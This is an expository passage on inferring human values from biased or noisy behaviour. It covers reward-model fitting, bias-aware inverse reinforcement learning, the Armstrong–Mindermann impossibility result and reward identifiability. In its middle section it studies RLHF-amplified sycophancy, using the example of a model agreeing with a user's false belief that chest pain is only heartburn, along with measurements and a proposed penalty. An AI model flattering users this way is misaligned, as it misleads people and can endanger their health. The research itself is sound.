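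Even when the majority preferences contain no cycle, the fitted reward can contradict them. Suppose doctors compare three plans for a patient. Treatment beats observation with 51% of the votes and beats sending the patient home with 60%, and observation beats sending the patient home with 99%. A reward function that ranked treatment first, observation second and sending the patient home last would match the majority on every pair. But minimizing the logistic loss on equal numbers of each comparison gives observation the highest reward.

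Dong and colleagues attribute the explanation to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), who showed that the fitted rewards rank responses as a Borda count does. A Borda count ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others, which here is 74% for observation, 55.5% for treatment and 20.5% for home. To see why the logistic loss does the same, set its derivative with respect to r(A) to zero. The result is that

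average of σ(r(A) − r(j)) over all responses j = average share who prefer A to j,

where A counts as even with itself. The left side rises with r(A), and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher average share must therefore have a higher reward. With squared loss the link is more direct, since each reward equals twice the average share, plus a constant.

Putting observation first may be sensible, because in one set of votes that gives these figures, 40% of the doctors consider treatment the worst of the three plans. But the result depends on which alternatives the developer happens to include, and how often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how strongly it can depend on them, using an example with four responses. Responses a and b agree with a user's false belief, while c and d correct it.

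| Response | How common | Average share of votes | Fitted reward | Average share if equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (corrects) | 30% | 53.6% | 0.145 | 44.7% |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 50.6% | 0.024 | 58.6% |
| a (agrees) | 10% | 43.2% | −0.274 | 38.3% |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 43.1% | −0.281 | 58.5% |

Of the four responses, d has the lowest reward, even though people prefer it to c 94% of the time and to a 87% of the time. This is because they prefer b to d 98% of the time, and b is the most common response. If all four were equally common, the same preferences would rank d second instead of last, almost level with b, and c third instead of first.

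Shapira and colleagues built the example to show that a bias in the labels may not appear in the reward. Averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, the log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mostly because of the lopsided vote between b and d, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward favours agreement if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors in predicting these votes.

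### Learning the labels' mistakes

Every guarantee so far concerns agreement with the labels. Suppose doctors with c = 0.1 label which patients to treat, but halve every probability when they decide. A flexible model with zero excess risk learns their mistaken threshold of 0.2 whether it is trained with logistic, squared or hinge loss, and the calibration inequality guarantees that no other model would agree with the labels more often. Under the second reading of the logistic loss, we don't need to know the shape of people's random errors as long as the majority still chooses correctly, but the model can still learn an error that most people share.

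Optimising the learned reward can then make the error much more common. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Suppose a user insists that his chest pain is only heartburn, and the model either agrees or tells him to call an ambulance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to earn a high learned reward without moving too far from a base model. In the ideal case the result is

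π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(k r(y)),

where k is the strength of optimisation. If the base model agrees with a share s of the time, training changes that share by

s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(k r) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over correcting ones, and Z is the average over all responses. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When k is small, this simply means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

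For example, suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and labellers prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons. If all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses have another, the gap between the two rewards is logit(0.55) ≈ 0.2. With k = 1 the trained model agrees 23% of the time, but with k = 10 it agrees 65% of the time, so the labellers' slight preference has more than tripled the rate of a dangerous answer. With stronger optimisation the outcome also depends on exceptional responses, so a few corrections with very high rewards could reverse the effect. If the base model never agrees, s is zero and there are no agreeing responses to amplify.

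Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons give higher rewards for agreeing with a user than for correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a different language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and decreased on the others.

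The test supports the link from reward to behaviour better than the link from labels to reward, because the researchers did not measure the labellers' bias. They also used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, so some of the difference in reward may be due to tone. On most prompts, the reward favoured the correction.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above the base model's level is log(m₁/m₀)/k, or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the heartburn example this is 0.2, which equals the labellers' bias. They did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them, and the labels don't include this information.

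## Models that describe the bias itself

None of the models so far recovers the values of the doctor who halves every probability. Some researchers therefore argue that the observer should include the error in the model. Suppose the doctor treats when b × q ≥ c, where b is the factor by which she misreads risks. If she starts treating at q = t, then c = b × t. With b = ½ and t = 0.2, the observer recovers her true value, c = 0.1.

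The difficulty is finding b, because her decisions alone reveal only the ratio c/b. Some other biases leave more of a trace.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who hold false beliefs and people who give in to temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 when day 30 comes. The model covers both "Naive" people, who do not foresee this switch, and "Sophisticated" people, who foresee it and plan around it.

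In one of their examples, Alice can eat at a vegetarian cafe or at either of two identical doughnut shops. She walks towards the cafe, passes close to the second doughnut shop and goes in. An observer who allows only for noise will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, and will have to attribute her not going to the nearer doughnut shop to noise.

The inference reverses if Alice is Naive. Suppose the nearer doughnut shop is two steps away. The cafe is five steps away in another direction, and the second doughnut shop is on the way to it, three steps from the start. Let V be the cafe's value to Alice, D a doughnut's value, and k = 1. At the start, the cafe feels worth V/6 and the nearer doughnut D/3, so setting off for the cafe shows that V is more than 2D. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut feels worth D and the cafe V/3, so going in shows that V is less than 3D. Alice therefore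 values the cafe two to three times as much as the doughnut she ate.

The observer does not need to know k. For a general k, the same two comparisons put V/D between (1 + 5k)/(1 + 2k) and 1 + 2k. The first limit is below the second only when k is above ¼, and it is then always above 1.5. The observer can therefore infer from Alice's walk that she is impatient and prefers the cafe, provided that she is Naive and her steps are not just noise. The halving doctor's decisions contain no such inconsistency.

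Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise together. They assign a prior probability to every combination of these and update it with Bayes' rule. In one test, a person ate at a doughnut chain twice and at a cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoided the doughnut shops. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and a higher probability when they lowered the prior probability of heavy noise.

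They also asked people to judge the same walks. Of 50 people who saw the three meals, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show much. Another experiment gives better support. Its 120 participants already had evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation when the walker took a detour or got a doughnut.

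When a closed noodle shop lay on the long route, people more often thought the walker took that route because they wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. The same walk can therefore be evidence of a preference for the cafe or for noodles, depending on which error the observer considers. The walker is invented and has no true preferences, so Evans and colleagues could only compare their model with human judgement. They acknowledge that the field needs a better standard.

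### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from behaviour.

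One approach describes a person by a planner, a function that takes a map of the task and a reward function and returns what the person will do. A biased person has a different planner from an optimal one. The approach represents the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles the standard calculation of optimal behaviour. Because the network is differentiable, an observer can calculate how a small change in its weights or in the reward would change the predicted behaviour. If the rewards are known, the observer adjusts the weights until the predictions match the person's behaviour. The observer can then hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

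Adjusting both from scratch does not work, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption, and added one of two others:

- The observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. The observer learns the planner from those and then uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.
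- The person is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

For the doctor, known rewards could come from a simulated emergency room. If researchers set c at 0.1 there and she treats only when q is at least 0.2, the observer learns that she halves risks and can correct her threshold for real patients. Assuming that she is close to optimal would not help, because an optimal planner with c = 0.2 already fits her real decisions perfectly, so training would leave the planner unchanged.

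Shah and colleagues tested the method on 14 × 14 grids with 8,000 demonstrations from each simulated person. Six acted without noise: an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two people who misjudged where their moves would take them, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows the reward the observer could earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

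| Method | People without noise | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns planner, assumes near-optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, assumes optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner gave the best average, but much of the advantage came from adapting to the amount of noise. For people without noise, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the method with known rewards reached about 99%, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

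In the last row, an exact calculation that ignored the biases beat the learned planner for every person whose choices had no noise, so the network's inaccuracy did more harm than ignoring the biases did. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approach needs better differentiable planners. In the meantime, they recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about particular biases.

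### Errors that repeat

An observer can also allow for systematic errors without specifying them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) starts from the fact that people are consistent, so someone who takes a poor route today will probably take it again tomorrow. The Boltzmann model doesn't capture this because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Suppose a commuter can take route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1, and takes A four days running. With β = 1 and the rewards known, the Boltzmann model still gives B a 72% probability on the fifth day.

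Laidlaw and Dragan apply the noise to the whole policy, the rule that determines how a person acts in every state. The probability that a person has policy π is

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The person draws a policy once and then keeps to it. Each action the observer sees makes some policies more probable and others less, and the prediction for the next action is an average over the policies, weighted by their updated probabilities. After four days of route A, this model predicts A again with a probability of 73%.

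A policy can be random, so the model also needs a starting assumption about how much people vary their actions in the same state. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours people who nearly always take the same action. Since nobody can list every policy, they trained a neural network that turns each random vector into a different policy, with an objective that favours high reward and variety among the policies. They simulated thousands of these policies and trained a second network to predict a person's next action from the earlier ones.

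The main consequence for inferring values is that repeated errors provide less evidence. Suppose a doctor sends home four similar patients in a row. One candidate value of c gives a 30% chance of sending such a patient home, and another gives 70%. If the noise is independent for each patient, the four decisions favour the second value by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. If the doctor always treats such patients the same way, the decisions favour it by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, because the last three add no information.

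The model is also closely linked to bounds on excess risk. Suppose q is spread evenly, every policy is a threshold t, and β multiplies the average loss per patient. The excess risk is then (t − c)²/2, so the probability of a threshold t is proportional to exp(−β(t − c)²/2). Away from the ends of the scale, this is a bell curve around c with a standard deviation of 1/√β. With β = 100, an observer who sees the halving doctor switch at 0.2 will estimate c at about 0.2, give or take 0.1. The estimate is still centred on the wrong value, but further decisions will not make the observer more certain of it, whereas they would under the ordinary noise model.

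Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well the model predicts people's actions, not how well it infers their values. They used records of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about cooking and delivering soup, and gave the model the game's true reward. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on many other people's games, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

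This advantage is somewhat inflated because most of the players' actions were staying still. A version with no information about the reward also seemed to predict well, but mainly by predicting that players would stay still. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, the Boltzmann model improved and the version without reward information did poorly, but the policy model still beat both. They expect a model that predicts people better to infer rewards better too, but leave testing this to future work.

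A smaller change is to let β vary with the situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. Because the formula multiplies β(s) by the reward in each state, the two can't be separated using one person's behaviour. For example, a doctor who is careless with dizzy patients looks the same as one who cares less about them. The method therefore needs several people who share a goal, and it treats what they have in common as the reward. Carelessness common to all of them could still be mistaken for part of the reward. The method remains a proposal because Lerner did not run the planned experiments on human data.

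*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each demonstrator with a separate β and an error in how they perceive the reward. This error is closer to a bias because it can push their choices in a consistent direction.

### When a known bias helps

An observer can learn more from a person with a known error than from a flawless one. Suppose that all of a hospital's patients have q = 0 or q = 0.3, and that the observer wants to know whether a doctor's c is 0.1 or 0.2. A flawless doctor treats the patients with q = 0.3 either way. A doctor who halves probabilities reads 0.3 as 0.15, so she treats these patients if her c is 0.1 and doesn't if it is 0.2. If the observer knows that she halves probabilities, her decision about one such patient is enough to determine c. If the riskier patients had q = 0.15 instead, the observer could learn c from the flawless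 doctor but not from the halving doctor, who would treat nobody in either case.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect with simulated people. They changed the Bellman equation, the standard calculation of optimal behaviour, one part at a time to produce eight kinds of error, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness. In small random tasks, seven of the eight errors, each at its most informative strength, led to better inference than optimal behaviour did if the observer knew the error exactly. At many other strengths, the errors made inference worse.

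In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer considers four reward functions that put different weights on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. That difference in behaviour removes about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this.

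They also proved that Boltzmann noise can reveal everything about the reward in a task where optimal behaviour reveals nothing. For example, when a heart attack is obvious, a doctor reveals her c only if she makes errors.

The benefit disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann noise for people with other biases, the results could be worse than simply keeping the prior. In one of their grids, a short-sighted walker goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

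However, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of an observer who modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person was in fact planning only a few steps ahead.

### Models of raters and users

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob and colleagues (2024) assume that people plan step by step and stop early. Their model infers each person's goals and planning time together. It predicted routes, chess moves and the meaning of people's utterances at least as well as Boltzmann models did. The inferred planning times also correlated with the chess players' skill, which suggests that they measure something real.

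*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* asks a language model to judge whether a cognitive bias probably affected a rater's comparison, and adjusts β for that comparison accordingly. A low β reduces a suspect comparison's influence on the reward model. The paper reports that this produced a more rational model even from strongly biased data. Correcting a biased answer, rather than only giving it less weight, would require knowing which way the bias pushed the rater and how far.

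*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters who work under psychological strain. Its mixture model shows why adding raters doesn't help if strain shifts their preferences in a consistent direction. For example, if 48% of unstrained raters prefer response A, 78% of strained raters do, and one rater in five is strained, then 54% of all ratings favour A. A reward model trained on this pair will therefore rank A higher. The paper proposes an audit to look for such a pattern in trained models. The audit could not show that strain caused the pattern, because that would take data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

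### Two objections

One objection is that no list of biases will ever be complete. People make many kinds of errors, psychologists have probably not found them all, and the same person may make different errors in different tasks. Chan and colleagues' results with approximate models partly address this objection, since they suggest that the observer can benefit from a description that is only roughly right. But the experiments covered one bias at a time, in simulated people, whereas a doctor may halve probabilities, ignore the ECG and get tired on the same shift. The policy model doesn't need a list, but it doesn't show which habits are errors when the reward is unknown.

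In practice, researchers have moved slowly beyond the simplest description. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to set β by hand.

The other objection is that a model flexible enough to describe any bias can also attribute to bias what comes from the person's values. For example, if b can be any positive number, a threshold of 0.2 fits every value of c. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not solve such problems in general. The problem can be serious in practice: when Shah and colleagues adjusted the planner and the rewards together, without the initial training on optimal behaviour and without knowing any of the rewards, their method earned only about 3% of the maximum reward.

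Those who model biases reply that outside evidence can limit the bias b, and that even a rough limit on b limits what the values could be. If tests showed that doctors estimate risks at between half and all of their true size, a threshold of 0.2 would put c between 0.1 and 0.2.

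## Whether values can be separated from errors

Behaviour alone, however complete the record, is compatible with any values, so an observer also needs outside evidence about a person's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill and biases. The planner turns the reward function into the person's policy, π = p(R), and the observer has to recover both p and R from π.

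Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy π. Even then, the observer cannot rule out any reward function R, because for every R some planner maps R to π. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

### Five accounts of one doctor

Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose q is at least 0.2 and nobody else. Each row of the table explains her rule completely.

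| How she plans | What she wants | What a system serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every probability, then picks the best action | Few errors, with c = 0.1 | Treat if q ≥ 0.1 |
| Picks the best action | Few errors, with c = 0.2 | Treat if q ≥ 0.2 |
| Picks the worst action | Many errors, with c = 0.2 | Treat if q < 0.2 |
| Picks the best action | To follow this very rule | Copy her |
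| Follows the rule whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything |

The third row describes an anti-rational doctor, who has the reverse of ordinary values and always fails to achieve them. A system that took this row to be true would treat healthy people and send sick people home.

Without further assumptions, the observer cannot guarantee a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a system does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as any system could lose under any reward function. To see why, let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst behaviour. The system's losses under R and −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

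### Why simpler explanations do not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, running p on R gives π, so the pair cannot be much simpler than π. But a program that outputs π needs only a short addition to output one of the odd explanations. It can add either a planner that always follows π and a reward of zero everywhere, as in the last row of the table, or a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward of 1 for doing what π does. These explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

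The same argument applies to reversed values. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Choosing the simplest explanation is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The proof depends on the choice of programming language, because the language determines how long each explanation is. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations above are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Even a short addition can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem does not establish which explanation the prior would favor, and there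 is little reason to expect it to be the sensible one, since a program can search for the worst action as easily as for the best.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the odd ones. One reason they give is that a full account of a person's errors has to include a lot of detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds, so any particular account contains choices that the observed behaviour doesn't settle. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation is roughly as complex as the odd ones, so simplicity still doesn't single it out.

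Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent explanation is still about as simple as before. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the explanation that the doctor is indifferent, since a reward of zero is simple, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanation that she wants to follow her own rule.

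### Assumptions that block the argument

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer lacks a normative assumption, which is a belief about what people are likely to value, or about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observation. Some such assumptions are easy to accept. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the right decision has a lower loss than the wrong one, which excludes the doctor who wants errors and the doctor who wants nothing. They also assume that the loss depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is having a heart attack, which excludes the doctor who wants to follow her own rule.

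This leaves the first two rows of the table, which are harder to choose between because both are believable. The strangest explanations make the theorem striking, but they are the easiest to exclude. In practice, the observer has to choose between plausible accounts of how a person errs, and these can still imply very different values.

Asking the doctor does not avoid the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. An observer who believes her assumes that she knows her own values and reports them honestly. People make assumptions like this all the time, and their judgements of one another often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation.

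The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only what a person does, not how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who stays in the game with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose to flatter her opponent, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether she stays in when those chances are high or low. But the observer would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which for a human brain requires another assumption.

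### What remains ambiguous when the planner is known

Even when an observer knows exactly how a person plans, different reward functions can produce the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into groups on this basis. Unlimited data identifies the person's group, but not which reward function in it is theirs. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use.

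For a Boltzmann-rational person in a known environment, with β and the discount factor γ also known, the members of a group differ by potential shaping. To shape a reward function, assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, a doctor decides each day whether a patient should be in hospital or at home. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(hospital) = 0 and Φ(home) = 10.

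| What happens | Daily reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient stays in hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient goes home | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Patient stays at home | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Patient returns to hospital | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The daily reward gives 1 for each day that starts with the patient at home. The shaped reward gives nothing for being at home, but adds 9 when the patient goes home and subtracts 9 when the patient returns to hospital. Over a whole plan, the shaped reward differs from the daily reward only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. So under both rewards, being at home tomorrow is better than being in hospital by 0.9, wherever the patient is today. A Boltzmann doctor with β = 1 makes the better choice 71% of the time under either reward, so the observer can't tell whether she values days at home or discharges.

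Optimal behaviour reveals less about values than noisy behaviour does, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. If each day at home were worth 2, the gap would be 1.8 and the noisy doctor would choose correctly 86% of the time. A flawless doctor would always choose correctly, whether a day at home was worth 2 or 0.01. Even without knowing β, an observer can use a noisy doctor's choices to compare the gaps in different states, which a flawless doctor's choices may not allow.

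### The same problem in economics

Economists had studied this ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which extend the random-utility model to tasks with many steps by adding a fresh Gumbel shock to each option at every step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model and the causal-entropy model of IRL produce the same behaviour for the same reward when the scale and mean of the shocks are suitably fixed. Economists attribute the randomness to shocks, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a preference for spread-out choices. No record of states and actions can show which explanation is right.

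The reward in this model is also identifiable only up to potential shaping, which Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). They resolve this by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor, and setting its reward to zero. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the analyst specifies its cost in advance.

The anchor settles everything else. The log-odds of choosing an action over the anchor give the difference between their long-run values. If V(s) is the long-run value of state s, and π(anchor | s) is the probability of choosing the anchor there, then

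V(s) = γ × (average V of the next state after the anchor) − log π(anchor | s).

This equation has only one solution because γ is below 1. Once the observer knows V, they can calculate each action's long-run value, then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the action's immediate reward.

In the hospital example, an economist might take leaving the patient where they are as the anchor. Only the shaped reward gives this action a value of zero in both states, so the economist would conclude that the doctor values discharges. Machine learning researchers sometimes assume instead that the reward depends only on the current state, which selects the daily reward, up to a constant. Adversarial IRL, which is designed to learn this split from data, relies on the same assumption. Kang shows that the method also needs predictable transitions, sufficiently connected and well-covered states,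 and training that reaches its exact optimum.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right for describing the doctor's current behaviour, but the choice of anchor can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose that in another hospital half of all attempted discharges fail and the patient stays. A system that has learned a reward of 9 for ordering a discharge would now readmit patients who are already at home, because readmission reduces the total reward by 9 but the repeated attempts to discharge the patient again add 14.7 on average, after discounting. A system that has learned the daily reward instead would leave them at home.

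Skalse and colleagues explain that this is possible because behaviour in one environment gives no information about the reward for transitions that never happen there, such as a failed discharge in the first hospital. If the observer had tied the bonus to the patient's arrival home, the shaped reward would have remained safe, because potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. Watching the doctor in both hospitals could also have revealed the difference.

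### People who discount hyperbolically

Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour only if the person and the system discount future rewards in the same way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what happens when they don't. It covers hyperbolic discounting and other forms that don't shrink rewards by a constant factor per step, including planning only a fixed number of steps ahead.

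In their example, a person can buy a gym membership, which has utility −1, and then exercise, which has utility −16 and brings benefits worth 30 one step later. The person can go home at any point, which has utility 0. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

A "resolute" person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and does not buy it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each by applying the Boltzmann formula to the values that person would calculate. They prove that, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, the naive and sophisticated versions identify the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping. They leave open exactly how far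 the resolute version identifies the reward, and they do not test which version best describes people.

The remaining ambiguity can reverse a system's advice. Suppose an observer knows that someone is naive and exactly how they discount, and sees that they usually buy a membership and then usually skip the gym. The original values fit this behavior, but so do those of a person who gains 1 from buying a membership, loses 1 by exercising and gets no later benefit. In both cases, the person values buying 1 more than going home at the start, and later values going home 1 more than exercising, so the noisy choices have the same probabilities. But a system that didn't discount the future would advise exercise under the original values and advise against it under the alternative.

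Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any task of limited length, and under all three models, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but a different best behaviour under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two forms of discounting treat a delay of one step identically. To infer more, the observer must restrict which reward functions to consider. Evans and colleagues could infer that Alice preferred the cafe because they assumed that a doughnut was worth the same to her at either shop.

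### Watching a biased user or intervening

An observer who cannot identify a bias by watching might identify it by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed but unknown probability of success. The user correctly updates their beliefs from what they perceive, then samples a success rate for each option from those beliefs and chooses the option with the highest rate. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

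The main theorem about observation concerns a user who misperceives outcomes at a constant rate. Suppose two treatments succeed 80% and 50% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then perceives success rates of 90% and 75%. An unbiased user whose treatments really succeed at those rates perceives the same rates, so both users make the same choices with the same probabilities. No method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which user it is, however long the observer watches. In a simulation, three classification methods were right 50% of the time on records of up to 800 choices. This checks the calculation but adds no evidence about people, because the simulated users met the theorem's assumptions exactly.

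The result also concerns separating bias from facts rather than from values, because the model assumes that the user wants successes. In the doctor's case, the observer knows the risks and has to infer the values.

The paper studies intervention using a user with confirmation bias. The more confident this user is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The observer forces one option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The paper proves that if the bias is strong enough for the user's initial confidence, the observer can identify it with as little error as they like using a finite number of forced failures.

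In simulations, the choices of the two kinds of user became 90% distinguishable after 16 rounds if the observer also dictated which option the user took, and after 27 if the user chose freely. The proven bound was 260 rounds. But the bias in this test was extreme, since at the start the biased user would notice only about one failure in 3,600. The method also worked for much weaker biases than the theorem covers, though it had not succeeded after 600 rounds for the weakest. The researchers consider even 16 forced failures too disruptive for real users, and think fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

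The two theorems concern different biases, so they do not yet establish that there is a bias that intervention can reveal but observation cannot. Whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias remains open. Forced failures can be useless for detecting a constant misperception. For example, a user who sometimes misses successes but never imagines them perceives every forced failure correctly, just as an unbiased user does.

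Intervention does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the person would respond in any situation. Intervention does help an observer who has already narrowed the possible biases to a few.

### What each model can identify

The models that recover c exactly all assume a particular form of error. Data can refute this assumption, as when no value of c fits the doctor who ignores the ECG. But a good fit alone does not confirm it, because a different error combined with different values can fit the same data just as well. This happens with the noisy doctor who halves every probability and with the two doctors who each look at a different test.

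In the table, the entries for restricted choice, bounded excess risk and surrogate losses draw on the results of Laidlaw and Russell.

| Model | What the observer can identify | From what data | Assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | c and β; in sequential tasks with β known, the reward up to potential shaping | Error rates at two or more levels of risk, which can include obvious cases | Errors become rarer as the stakes rise, at exactly the logistic rate |
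| Restricted choice | c | Patients whose risk is uncertain given the evidence the doctor uses; more of them if her limit is unknown | She makes no errors within her limit, and the observer knows the limit or a family that contains it and meets a smoothness condition |
| Bounded excess risk | A range for c | Decisions in uncertain cases; conflicting decisions, or several people with the same values, can narrow the range | The bound is correct |
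| Surrogate loss | c | Patients whose risk is uncertain | The surrogate uses the doctor's own weights and the true risks, and she can give each patient any score |
| Specific bias | c if the observer knows the size of the bias; otherwise sometimes only a combination, such as c/b | Decisions, together with tests of the bias or tasks with known rewards | The person has this bias and no other that matters |

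## What a wrong model of the person costs

None of the assumptions in that table is likely to be exactly true of a real doctor, but a false model may still be good enough if it leads to roughly the right values. Assuming the wrong choice set, for example, made no difference in most of Freedman and colleagues' simulations but caused very large losses in a few. More general studies have reached opposite conclusions. Skalse and Abate find that tiny mistakes in the model can make the inferred values badly wrong, while Hong, Bhatia and Dragan find that the error in the inferred values is usually in proportion to the error in the model.

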